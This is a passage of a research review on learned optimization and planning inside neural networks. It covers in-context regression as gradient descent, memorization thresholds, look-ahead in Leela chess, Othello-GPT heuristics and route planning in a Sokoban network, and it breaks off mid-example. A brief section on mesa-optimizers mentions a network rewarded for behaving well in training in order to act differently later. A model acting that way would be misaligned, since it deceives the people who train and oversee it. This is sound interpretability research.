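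Von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers on regression problems with ten-dimensional inputs and ten examples, using a new random rule for every prompt. A single linear attention layer learned to make almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent with the best step size. After a simple rescaling, its weights matched the constructed ones so well that averaging the two sets did not increase the error. The layer and gradient descent also failed in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. These shared failures are better evidence than shared successes, since any good regression method does well on familiar inputs. The result also fits theory, since *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of this kind can do no better than one such step.

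The evidence is weaker for deeper models. They outperformed ordinary gradient descent with one step per layer, but closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step, which helps when the inputs are not at right angles to each other. Matching a five-layer model required tuning ten additional parameters, and averaging the weights no longer worked. Standard softmax attention matched gradient descent less well, and a single softmax layer could not match it at all.

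A follow-up by von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, moved from regression prompts to next-token prediction. The sequences came from simulated physical systems in which each state s determines the next. Each pair of neighbouring states then serves as an example, and the network can fit a matrix Φ by reducing

Σ ½‖sₜ₊₁ − Φsₜ‖².

Attention can do this only if each position holds both its own state and the previous one. Linear probes could read the previous state almost perfectly from the first layer's output. That confirms a precondition of the theory, but many other algorithms also need to copy the previous token.

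### The task-diversity threshold

These experiments kept drawing new rules, so the models could not have memorized them. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues instead drew a fixed set of M rules and trained each transformer only on prompts generated from that set. The inputs had eight dimensions, and each prompt contained up to 16 examples with noisy outputs. The advantage of this set-up is that exact formulas exist both for what a model should predict if it has memorized the M rules and for what it should predict if it has learned to do regression in general.

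The memorizing predictor assumes that the M training rules are the only ones that exist. It takes a weighted average of them, and the weight of rule wⱼ is proportional to

exp(−Σᵢ (yᵢ − wⱼ·xᵢ)² / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Rules that fit the prompt badly get almost no weight. The general predictor is ridge regression,

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the example inputs and y lists their outputs. It is the best possible method if the rule could be any vector drawn from the bell-shaped distribution that produced the training rules.

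The memorizing predictor and ridge regression can give very different estimates. Suppose inputs are one-dimensional, training contained only the slopes 1 and 3, σ² is 0.25, and the prompt gives the example 1 → 1.8 ten times. The memorizing predictor puts almost all its weight on slope 1, the nearer of the two, and estimates 1.00. Ridge regression estimates 18/10.25, or about 1.76. With more of the same examples, ridge regression gets closer to 1.8, while the memorizing predictor stays at 1.

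Raventós and colleagues measured the average squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of each formula, on the training rules and on new ones. When trained on up to about 64 rules, the transformer had an error close to the memorizing predictor's and did badly on new rules. With more training rules, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression.

This shift looks gradual if the amount of training is fixed, but the effect of further training reverses at a threshold. More prompts per rule made the model more like the memorizing predictor when there were fewer than about 2¹⁴ (16,384) rules, and more like ridge regression when there were more than 2¹⁵ (32,768). The move toward ridge regression is surprising because the memorizing predictor always has the lowest possible training error. Above the threshold, the model matched ridge regression even on new rules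 halfway between two training rules, where the memorizing predictor did much worse.

The threshold depends on the model and the task. In a smaller transformer, it was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² rules. Making that model deeper or wider raised the threshold, while weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered it. The threshold grew only in proportion to the number of input dimensions, from roughly 2¹⁴ for eight dimensions to 2¹⁶ for 32, although the space of possible rules grows exponentially.

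This result separates a summary of particular training tasks from a general algorithm unusually cleanly. Above the threshold, a model's method no longer depends on which rules it saw in training, but it still depends on the distribution they came from. When the rules came from a differently shaped distribution, the models learned the best method for that distribution instead.

### When models switch strategy

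Some models learn the general method first and then lose it as training continues. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. The memorizing predictor fits the training data better, but it is more complex because it has to store every task. They model a transformer's output as a weighted average of the two predictors, where the log-odds in favour of memorizing are

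η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β).

Here N is the amount of training and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average training error is than the general predictor's. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorizing and general predictors, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data each one needs. The constants α, β and γ are fitted. Early in training the complexity term dominates and favours the general predictor. The first term grows with N, so the model can switch to memorizing later. More tasks make the memorizing predictor more complex and delay the switch. If there are so many tasks that the two predictors almost agree, ΔL is close to zero and the switch may never happen.

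Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on regression, classification, and predicting the next ball drawn from an urn after seeing earlier draws. With only the three fitted constants, the formula predicted the transformers' outputs across many training lengths and numbers of tasks, with an average R² of 0.97 for regression. It also accounted for wider networks tending to memorize more. However, the formula describes only the outputs. A network whose predictions lie between the two formulas might contain two competing circuits, or one circuit that does something in between.

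Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found separate circuits for memorizing and generalizing. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K ten-state Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. The general circuit is an induction head that averages over the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. The memorizing circuit encodes every pair of neighbouring states and averages the codes into a single vector that identifies the chain. The model then uses this vector to retrieve the stored probabilities for that chain. When the researchers copied the vector from a sequence of chain B into a run on chain A, the model made predictions for chain B.

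They also found two thresholds in the number of chains. With fewer than about 94, the model memorizes the chains before an induction head can form. Between 94 and roughly 7,000, the induction head forms first, but memorizing eventually takes over if training continues. Above 7,000, an estimate they extrapolated from smaller numbers, the network cannot store and retrieve enough chains for memorizing to be worthwhile. The lower threshold depends on how fast each circuit forms. When the researchers slowed only the learning of the induction head, this threshold roughly doubled. When they gave the network the identity of the chain, which makes memorizing easier, the threshold rose tenfold.

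In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues saw models drift slowly towards memorizing even with many tasks, whereas Raventós and colleagues had reported that models above their threshold only get closer to the general method. Both could be right if there are two thresholds and one set of models was below the upper one and the other above it, but nobody has tested this directly. Theorists have found the same broad pattern in models simple enough to solve mathematically. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), error on new tasks rises during training with 10 tasks and falls steadily with 100. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) reports that more diverse tasks narrow the gap between performance on old and new tasks, sometimes by worsening performance on the old ones.

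Gibson and colleagues' analysis also bears on one of the arguments against learned search, that gradient descent would struggle to assemble an algorithm whose parts are useless on their own. An induction head needs one layer that attends to the previous state and another that looks for matches. In a simplified transformer, the researchers found that small regularities in the data cause each part to start forming before the other exists. For example, a chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, which rewards a little attention to the previous state. When they removed this regularity, that attention grew more slowly at first. An induction head is far simpler than a tree search, but the analysis shows how gradient descent can overcome this obstacle in one case.

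### Do language models do this?

The regression experiments trained transformers specifically to learn from examples, but language models acquire this ability from ordinary text. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) found that in-context learning in language models matches gradient descent poorly. They gave Meta's LLaMA-7B up to eight examples of a text classification task in its prompt, separately fine-tuned the model on the same examples by gradient descent, and compared the ten most probable next tokens under each method. These overlapped consistently less than the top ten tokens from two prompts with the same examples in a different order.

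In-context learning and gradient descent also respond differently to the order of examples. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA's predictions changed with the order, and they changed more than under versions of gradient descent that process examples in sequence. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. On a news classification task, its accuracy was 42% with eight examples and 69% with 512. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may recognize the task from the prompt and then use what it learned about that task in training.

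These results are strong evidence against the idea that in-context learning is equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model. They provide less evidence about the original proposal, in which attention layers fit a small linear model that exists only in the activations. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate this by fine-tuning part of a single layer, but they could not search everywhere such a model might be. They call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

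They also point out that the constructed weights are almost all zeros, while LLaMA's are not. This is weak evidence, because only certain products of the weight matrices have to match the construction. Rotating the keys and queries together would fill in the zeros without changing what the layer computes.

A more basic difficulty is that several algorithms can give nearly the same predictions. In the example with inputs at right angles, one gradient step and an exact least-squares solution both predict 1. The sum Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x) is also commonly read as an average of known outputs weighted by how similar their inputs are to the new one, with no gradient involved. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes another algorithm for transformers that classify examples, a form of gradient descent with a more flexible measure of similarity. Different circuits can also produce similar behaviour. Gibson and colleagues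 showed that their memorizing circuit can match the induction head on new chains if it has enough training chains and a large enough vector.

The equivalence also holds in the other direction. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues, 2026) explains that any linear layer trained by gradient descent gives the same output as linear attention over all its training examples. One could therefore describe an ordinary trained layer as looking up its training data, or an attention layer as training on its prompt. Both descriptions are mathematically valid, so the equivalence alone is not a reason to say that a network contains an optimizer. A single layer that performs one gradient step does not compare candidates, so it does not search in the usual sense. The case for an internal optimizer is better in a deep network that repeatedly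 improves the same internal model, if researchers can trace those improvements from layer to layer.

### An optimizer whose objective is to fit the prompt

Von Oswald and colleagues borrow Hubinger and colleagues' term "mesa-optimizer" for this mechanism, because training produced it without anyone building it in. It fits a small linear model to the examples in the prompt, using squared error as its criterion. This objective doesn't depend on what happens after the network answers, so it doesn't favor one outcome in the world over another, or reward behaving well in training in order to act differently later. A network could have either this kind of mechanism or a long-term goal without the other.

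von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, build the optimizer in by design. Their layer keeps two running sums over the text so far, G = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ and H = Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ, and outputs

G(H + Λ)⁻¹q,

where Λ is a small term that keeps the solution stable. (The full version also gradually discounts older text.) This is the exact solution of a regularized least-squares problem, not a single step towards it. For the examples (1,0) → 2 and (1,1) → 1, where one gradient step gave w = (3,1), the layer recovers (2,−1) if Λ is negligible. It uses an iterative solver that can take more steps on harder inputs, at the price of more computation.

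MesaNet language models with up to one billion weights predicted text better than comparable transformers and other recurrent models, though transformers were better at recalling details from the prompt. MesaNet certainly contains an optimizer, and its objective is written in the code. But training determines the keys and values, so a researcher would still have to work out what each layer is fitting and how the rest of the network uses the result.

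## Chess, Othello and graph search: look-ahead or heuristics

In the regression experiments, researchers could compare a network with an exact formula for each method it might have learned. Board games, unlike ordinary text, offer a similar advantage for studying look-ahead. A chess engine can calculate the best move and the best replies to it, so researchers know what a representation of the future would have to contain.

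### A future move inside Leela

Jenner and colleagues gave the first strong evidence of look-ahead in a network trained to play well rather than to serve as a research example. They studied only the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines a neural network with tree search. The policy network assigns a probability to every legal move in a single forward pass, and without any search it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine the activations for a particular square. Its training data came from tree searches run with an earlier network, so it had to predict in one pass what a search would conclude.

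They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation. To keep only difficult ones, they discarded puzzles that a smaller Leela network could solve. They also discarded puzzles that the full network got wrong, because they would not know which continuation to look for. About 22,500 remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third if each player's turn counts as one move.

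For each puzzle, the researchers replaced the activations on one square in one layer with those from a slightly altered position. In layer 10, replacing the activations on the square where the third move lands reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's target and the square where the position was altered, produced an average reduction of only 0.55. In the example, the decision to move the knight to g6 depends on information stored at h4, a square no piece will reach for another two turns.

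One attention head, L12H12, often carries this information back to the first move's target square. The researchers zeroed the single attention weight connecting the two squares, out of about 1.5 million in the network. This reduced the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

Other heads seem to compute the consequences of future moves. In 78 of the network's 360 heads, attention follows the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. When the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land, except back to the square the rook came from. The network could still take the move into account, but not what the rook would do from its new square. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, this reduced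 the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

Finally, a simple probe identified the third move's target square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. These results show that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, which is look-ahead. They don't show search, because Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. The evidence is strongest for one kind of tactic, in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. This happens in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, and the effects were weaker in puzzles where it doesn't.

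### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether the same network looks further ahead. Patching the square of the fifth move had a noticeable effect in most groups of puzzles. Probes could detect the seventh move, but with low accuracy. L12H12 carries information back from the fifth move as well as the third. It seems to respond to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurs in moves one to three, three to five or five to seven, which suggests that the network reuses one mechanism instead of learning a separate rule for each distance.

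Other results suggest something more like a collection of specialized mechanisms. Head L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, and another head matters more when it doesn't. When all three moves land on different squares, patching any single head has little effect.

Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to which the network gave roughly equal probabilities. Patching the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other. The later moves of both lines therefore influence the decision, but the network may not be comparing the lines directly. Because the probabilities must add up to one, lowering one move's probability raises the other's, so two independent pattern detectors would give the same result. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't definitively separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

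Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found that a newer Leela network evaluates its candidate moves largely separately. They replaced both the MLPs and the attention layers with sparse approximations and identified the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves. On average, only 7% of the features in either set were in both, though this was more than the 0.17% expected by chance. The overlap fell to 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move.

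Neither study found anything like a tree search, in which the evaluation of one line of play determines which line to explore next. The network scores several candidate moves, partly by looking ahead, and picks the best. This could count as a shallow search under a broad definition, but any network that scores its possible outputs chooses between them in this way.

Lin and colleagues also describe a position in which the network misses an immediate checkmate, giving the mating queen move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When they switched off a feature that detects White's pawn on g2, a pawn irrelevant to the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 90.6%. A procedure that checked the result of every legal move would have found the mate wherever that pawn stood.

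### Solutions that the last layers discard

Such mistakes are not rare. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* applies Leela's output layer to the activations of earlier layers (the logit lens) to see which move the network would choose at each stage. It identifies 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer yields the correct move but the final output does not. In 87% of these "forgotten puzzles" the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chooses a quiet move instead.

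Look-ahead still seems to work in these positions. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. Cutting the same attention weight in L12H12 again reduced the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. The later layers increasingly favour moves that keep the player's king safe and reduce the opponent's threats.

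Steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering gained 519 solutions and lost 129. This supports the idea that learned caution overrides the result of look-ahead, but the steered network also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Since puzzle solutions tend to be aggressive, a push towards aggression probably helps even when look-ahead has not found the answer.

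When the researchers ran the training tree search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93% of its weight on the correct move, so the caution doesn't come from a training objective that rewards the wrong move. More likely, caution is usually right in ordinary games, and the network also applies it in unusual positions where it is wrong.

If a network looked ahead one move at a time from layer to layer, longer combinations might depend on deeper layers. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, offers some evidence from Maia-3, a network that imitates human players and takes a skill rating as an input. Litman raised the rating from 700 to 2500 without changing the weights, and removed each attention head in turn to see which affected a move. For forks, where one piece attacks two others, the average depth of the influential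 heads increased by 0.52 to 0.88 layers. But the increase did not clearly differ between checkmates in one, two and three moves, and even blunders came to depend on deeper heads. More skilled play uses deeper layers, but apparently not because each extra move of look-ahead needs more layers. This is only weak evidence about Leela, which learned from tree searches instead of human games.

### An attempt to decode whole positions

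*Visualizing neural network planning* describes an earlier, failed attempt to find planning in a chess network. It starts from the idea that a network might represent the states it considers in the same format as its input. If so, a decoder trained to reconstruct the current state could also reveal the other states the network considers.

This worked for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to fixed rules. The researchers trained a recurrent network to predict how many cells would be alive after two to four steps. They then applied a decoder, trained only to reconstruct the starting grid, to the network's later activations. The average correlation between the decoded grids and the real ones ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, depending on the set-up. *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination* (2024), a paper on the same method, explains that a network may learn to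 compute intermediate states without being trained to, if going one step at a time is the easiest way to predict the end state. The network simulates a future here but does not plan, because it has no actions to choose between.

The researchers then tried the method on an AlphaZero-style chess network. The decoded boards mostly looked like the current position with random pieces added or missing. Some layers gave valid queen moves, but not consistently. The post concludes that the network may not be searching, or that it may plan with more abstract representations that the method missed. The Leela results make the second explanation more plausible. Leela seems to store information about a future move on the square where the piece will land, and a decoder designed to output a complete board would probably miss it.

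### Othello: a board computed by narrow rules

The best-known evidence for heuristics comes from a network that clearly represents the state of a game. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a board, and each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the board or the rules.

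A network trained on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves made an illegal top prediction only 0.01% of the time. Memorized games cannot explain this, because a network trained without the games that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Probes with two layers had an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network, while linear probes never got below 20%. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes were more than 99% accurate when they classified discs as "mine" or "yours". The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, so it cannot make that switch. The earlier linear probes failed because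 the researchers had chosen the wrong labels, which is a good reason for caution when a probe fails to find a plan.

To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed one disc in the opposite colour. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Other transformers learn the board too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, on Othello and recovered the board from them with up to 99% accuracy.

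The 2024 interim report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* suggests that the network computes the board by combining many narrow rules. A short program could instead replay the game and flip the trapped discs after each move. One of the network's rules is that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. This rule is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and later layers have to correct the mistake. Some neurons track the move number, which is useful because corners are rarely legal early in the game.

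The network also uses narrow rules to get from the board to the legal moves. A move to an empty square is legal if a line of the opponent's discs lies between that square and one of the player's own discs, and there are 1,036 such patterns. The researchers looked for neurons that detect small groups of these patterns, and in three of the eight layers they found neurons that detect 75% of all the patterns almost perfectly.

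Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search for such rules. They described each neuron with a decision tree, a series of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. In the sixth layer (layer 5, counting from zero), these trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. They then switched off the neurons for one pattern, such as a particular diagonal that makes a square legal. Outside the centre of the board, the probability of moving to that square fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases, compared with 8% when a different pattern made the square legal.

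The rules therefore have specific effects, but they are only part of the mechanism, because most predictions survived the removal of the matching neurons. Singh and colleagues also cite "flip" circuits, found by another researcher, which carry changes of ownership from one turn to the next and do not fit narrow rules.

Othello-GPT learned from random games, so its training didn't reward choosing moves by their outcomes, and it provides no direct evidence about planning. It does show that a network can build an accurate and useful representation from many specialized rules. Leela's representation of a future move could be built the same way.

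### Arithmetic with many rules

Language models seem to do arithmetic in a similar way. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to get most answers right. One neuron responds when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes all the numbers in that range more probable. Others respond to patterns in one or both of the numbers in the prompt.

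Such rules could combine to produce an exact answer. Suppose, as an invented example, that a second neuron favours numbers ending in 8 and a third favours numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 satisfies all three rules, so the neurons' combined outputs give the right result even though no neuron has carried out the subtraction.

Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the most important neurons as heuristics of this kind. The figure depends on a fairly generous criterion, since they counted a neuron if its strongest inputs overlapped by more than 60% with those expected from a rule. Heuristics are also hard to distinguish from an algorithm here. The periodic mechanism that Feucht and colleagues found in a related Llama model also consists of simple patterns, but together they form a systematic way to add numbers.

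### Finding paths in graphs

Finding a path through a graph, a set of points with connections between them, is a purer test because a general algorithm works on any graph, while simple rules fail on many. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports that transformers can learn this task given the right training data. The researchers traced the algorithm in a trained model and found that each point's activations store the set of points reachable from it, and that successive layers merge these sets. If A leads to C in two steps and C leads to E in two steps, a layer can combine these facts to record that A leads to E.

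This weakens the argument that a network with n layers can look only n steps ahead. If each layer joins paths in pairs, the distance covered doubles with each layer, so ten layers could in principle cover about a thousand steps. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the graph's size. But these networks receive the whole graph as input, while a chess network has to generate future positions itself, and there are far too many to give each one its own place in the activations.

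The task also became harder for transformers to learn as graphs grew, and larger models did not reduce the difficulty. Letting the model write out intermediate steps did not solve the problem either.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, offer an explanation for a related task, deciding whether two points are connected. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve it exactly for graphs with a diameter (the largest number of steps needed to get from one point to another) of up to 3ᴸ, so three layers can handle a diameter of 27. The method is equivalent to taking powers of the adjacency matrix A, a table with a 1 for each pair of directly connected points. The entries of Aᵏ count the routes of k steps between each pair.

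Whether the network learns this method depends on its training data. Training on graphs within the network's capacity favours the exact algorithm, while training on larger graphs favours a heuristic based on how many connections each point has. Standard transformers also learned the exact algorithm when trained only on graphs within their capacity. This complicates the argument that hard problems favour learned search. Training on problems that are too hard for the network can instead produce a shortcut, because the exact method does not work on them and a rough guess still earns some reward.

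### How a large set of heuristics differs from search

On a board of fixed size, a complete enough set of rules would choose the same moves as a search, so the moves alone can't show which one a network contains. Examining the network's parts may not show it either. A commenter on the Othello report points out that each part of a standard circuit for addition performs only a simple logical operation, with "no algorithm in sight". Similarly, an ordinary program that checks for legal moves would look like unrelated local checks if all its checks ran at once.

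Othello-GPT may have to rely on heuristics. Replaying a game can take up to 60 sequential steps, but the network has only eight layers and can't feed a finished board from one move back into the early layers to compute the next board. Another commenter therefore thought that its heuristics might be close to the best solution available to a transformer with this architecture.

The first commenter suggests a criterion from circuit theory. A fixed circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so a task needs a different circuit for every size. Computer scientists call a family of circuits uniform if a single program can generate them all. By analogy, a set of heuristics amounts to an algorithm if a short description generates every rule in it. Othello-GPT's rules for legal moves come fairly close to meeting this criterion, since one sentence describes all 1,036 patterns. But that description comes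 from the researchers, and the network appears to have learned the patterns in small groups. If a pattern had never appeared in the training games, the network might well have failed to learn it, whereas a program that applied the general rule would handle it without any examples.

Generalization is therefore the most important practical difference, and the evidence from chess is mixed. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports that the rating of a chess transformer with 9 million weights fell from 2054 to 1539 in Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) found that another network followed the rules in very unfamiliar positions but only partly adapted its strategy to Chess960 and to Horde, a variant with very different armies. But against players on Lichess, it was almost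 as good at Chess960 as at ordinary chess. Weaker play in such variants would not rule out search.

Search and heuristics can also be distinguished without new positions. A search can usually improve its answer given time to consider more options, while a fixed set of rules gains nothing from extra time once all the rules have been applied. Removing one Othello rule mainly affects the moves that depend on it, whereas changing the goal of a search should redirect all its choices. Leela has some features of both. It reuses head L12H12 for moves at different distances, as a general procedure would, but it relies on different heads for different tactics, and nobody has found a single criterion in it that could be changed to redirect all of its play.

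## A Sokoban network whose planning has been partly traced

Nobody has traced how Leela arrives at the future moves it represents, but researchers have partly traced the planning of a much smaller network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They can describe much of how it builds a route, abandons it when it reaches a wall and chooses between two alternatives, and they have tested several of these steps by editing the network.

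### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The standard training levels have four boxes and four targets on a 10×10 grid whose edge squares are always walls.

The network design comes from *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019). The network, called a DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), is recurrent, and its activations form a stack of grids, or channels, each laid out like the board. It computes the new value at a square from the old values at that square and its neighbours, using the same small set of weights, called a kernel, everywhere on the board. In the version that later researchers studied most, three layers run three times for every move. The network also carries its activations over to the next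 move, so it can continue an earlier computation.

The research organization FAR AI trained and released its own copy, which has 1.29 million weights, about a hundredth as many as GPT-2 small. It learned from two billion moves on a set of 900,000 levels. The reward was 10 for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, with a penalty of 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every move. The training was model-free, and nobody gave the network the rules.

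### More time before the first move

Guez and colleagues preferred to define planning by a network's behaviour rather than its mechanism. They asked whether a network that imitated a planning algorithm almost perfectly should be ruled out as a planner because of how it works inside. They tested whether their network could handle new levels, learn from limited data and use extra thinking time. It solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. When they raised the number of boxes from four to seven, a number it had never seen in training, its performance fell by only 3.5%.

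Researchers gave the network more time by blocking its moves for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so it processed the same position repeatedly. This improved its results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose activations were not laid out like the board, did not improve.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in FAR AI's copy. Six thinking steps let it solve an extra 4.7% of levels, and further steps slightly reduced the gain. The extra time helped most on levels with long solutions and on levels where a greedy start fails. On levels that the network solved only with six thinking steps, it put its first box on a target about four moves too early without them. Some of the gain comes from preventing a disastrous opening move. But even without thinking steps, the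 network took more than six moves on average to put its first box on a target, so in many cases it must have used the extra time to find a better solution.

The network also gains thinking time by itself, by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although every move lowers its reward by 0.1. Most of these circles begin in the first five moves, and giving the network six thinking steps eliminated about three quarters of the early ones. The researchers also replaced circles of N moves with N thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the network then followed the same path as before for at least 30 moves.

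These results show that the network keeps computing something useful over several steps, but not what it computes. Each extra step gives it nine more layers of processing, which it could use to recognize more complicated patterns. The benefit of thinking time also did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined. Taufeeque and colleagues thought the behaviour strongly suggested search, but could not rule out "multi-step heuristics".

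### Reading the planned route and changing it

Bush and colleagues trained another DRC network and looked for plans inside it. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Each probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square, and had 160 weights.

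The probes did far better than probes trained on the raw picture of the board. Adding the neighbouring squares to their input hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores its plan for a square at that square. Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on FAR AI's network. Their best F1 scores, which penalize both false alarms and missed moves, were 86.4% for box movements and 72.3% for the agent's movements.

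When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In their examples, several routes grew at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. To measure this growth, they held the agent still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of internal computation. Over these rounds, the arrows increasingly matched what the agent later did.

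Their definition of planning also requires the agent to evaluate its plans, and the evidence for this is less direct. In some levels, the network first marks a short route that turns out to be blocked and then replaces it with a longer one. The network may have evaluated the short route and rejected it, or a pattern that took longer to compute may have overwritten that route without any evaluation.

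The interventions are better evidence that the plan affects what the agent does. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, 200 for the agent's path and 200 for a box's path. They added the probe's vector for "never" at squares on the short route, and the vector for the direction of the long route at its start. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent took the long route and solved 90.1 to 98.8% of the levels, compared with about 30% when they used random vectors of similar size. For box routes, the success rate was 56.2% when they edited the first layer and 80.6% when they edited the third, compared with 31.5% and 4.1% for random vectors.

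The researchers specified only the first step of the long route, so the network had to work out the rest. In the examples they show, its arrows also changed to mark the new route. Editing one arrow would not have this effect if the arrows only recorded the next move.

Taufeeque and colleagues had less success with edits in ordinary levels. They got the network to push a box in a chosen new direction in fewer than half of their attempts, and redirected the agent's movement in only 7%. The two sets of results are compatible, because the agent's walking plan seems to matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. In the levels Bush and colleagues built for the agent's path, the agent first has to walk to the part of the board where the boxes are.

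Edits failed when the push would have trapped a box against a wall. In an almost empty level, the researchers imposed a winding route for four moves. The network followed it for those moves and then switched to a simpler one, so it seems to keep revising its plan as it plays.

But a plan can exist without search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues considered their probing results conclusive evidence for a plan but very little evidence for search. They therefore argued for search mainly from the network's behaviour. They had not found two plans represented at the same time, or anything that seemed to record how good a plan was.

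### From box to target, step by step

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, moved from probes to the weights. They inspected all 96 channels in FAR AI's network and labeled 75. They call 59 of the labeled channels "path channels" because together they store the route. In a box-down channel, for example, a high value at a square means the network plans to push a box down from there.

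Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term path channels cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both because two boxes may cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel holds the second push until the first has happened, then passes it to a short-term channel.

To test whether these channels carry the plan from one move to the next, the researchers erased the information the channels had kept from earlier moves. This cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%, and doing so to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%. Editing the box-movement channels directly redirected the network in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for editing along the earlier probe's directions. Any change to a different direction counted as a success.

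One small level shows how the network builds and chooses a route. The target is below and to the right of the box, which can reach it equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down.

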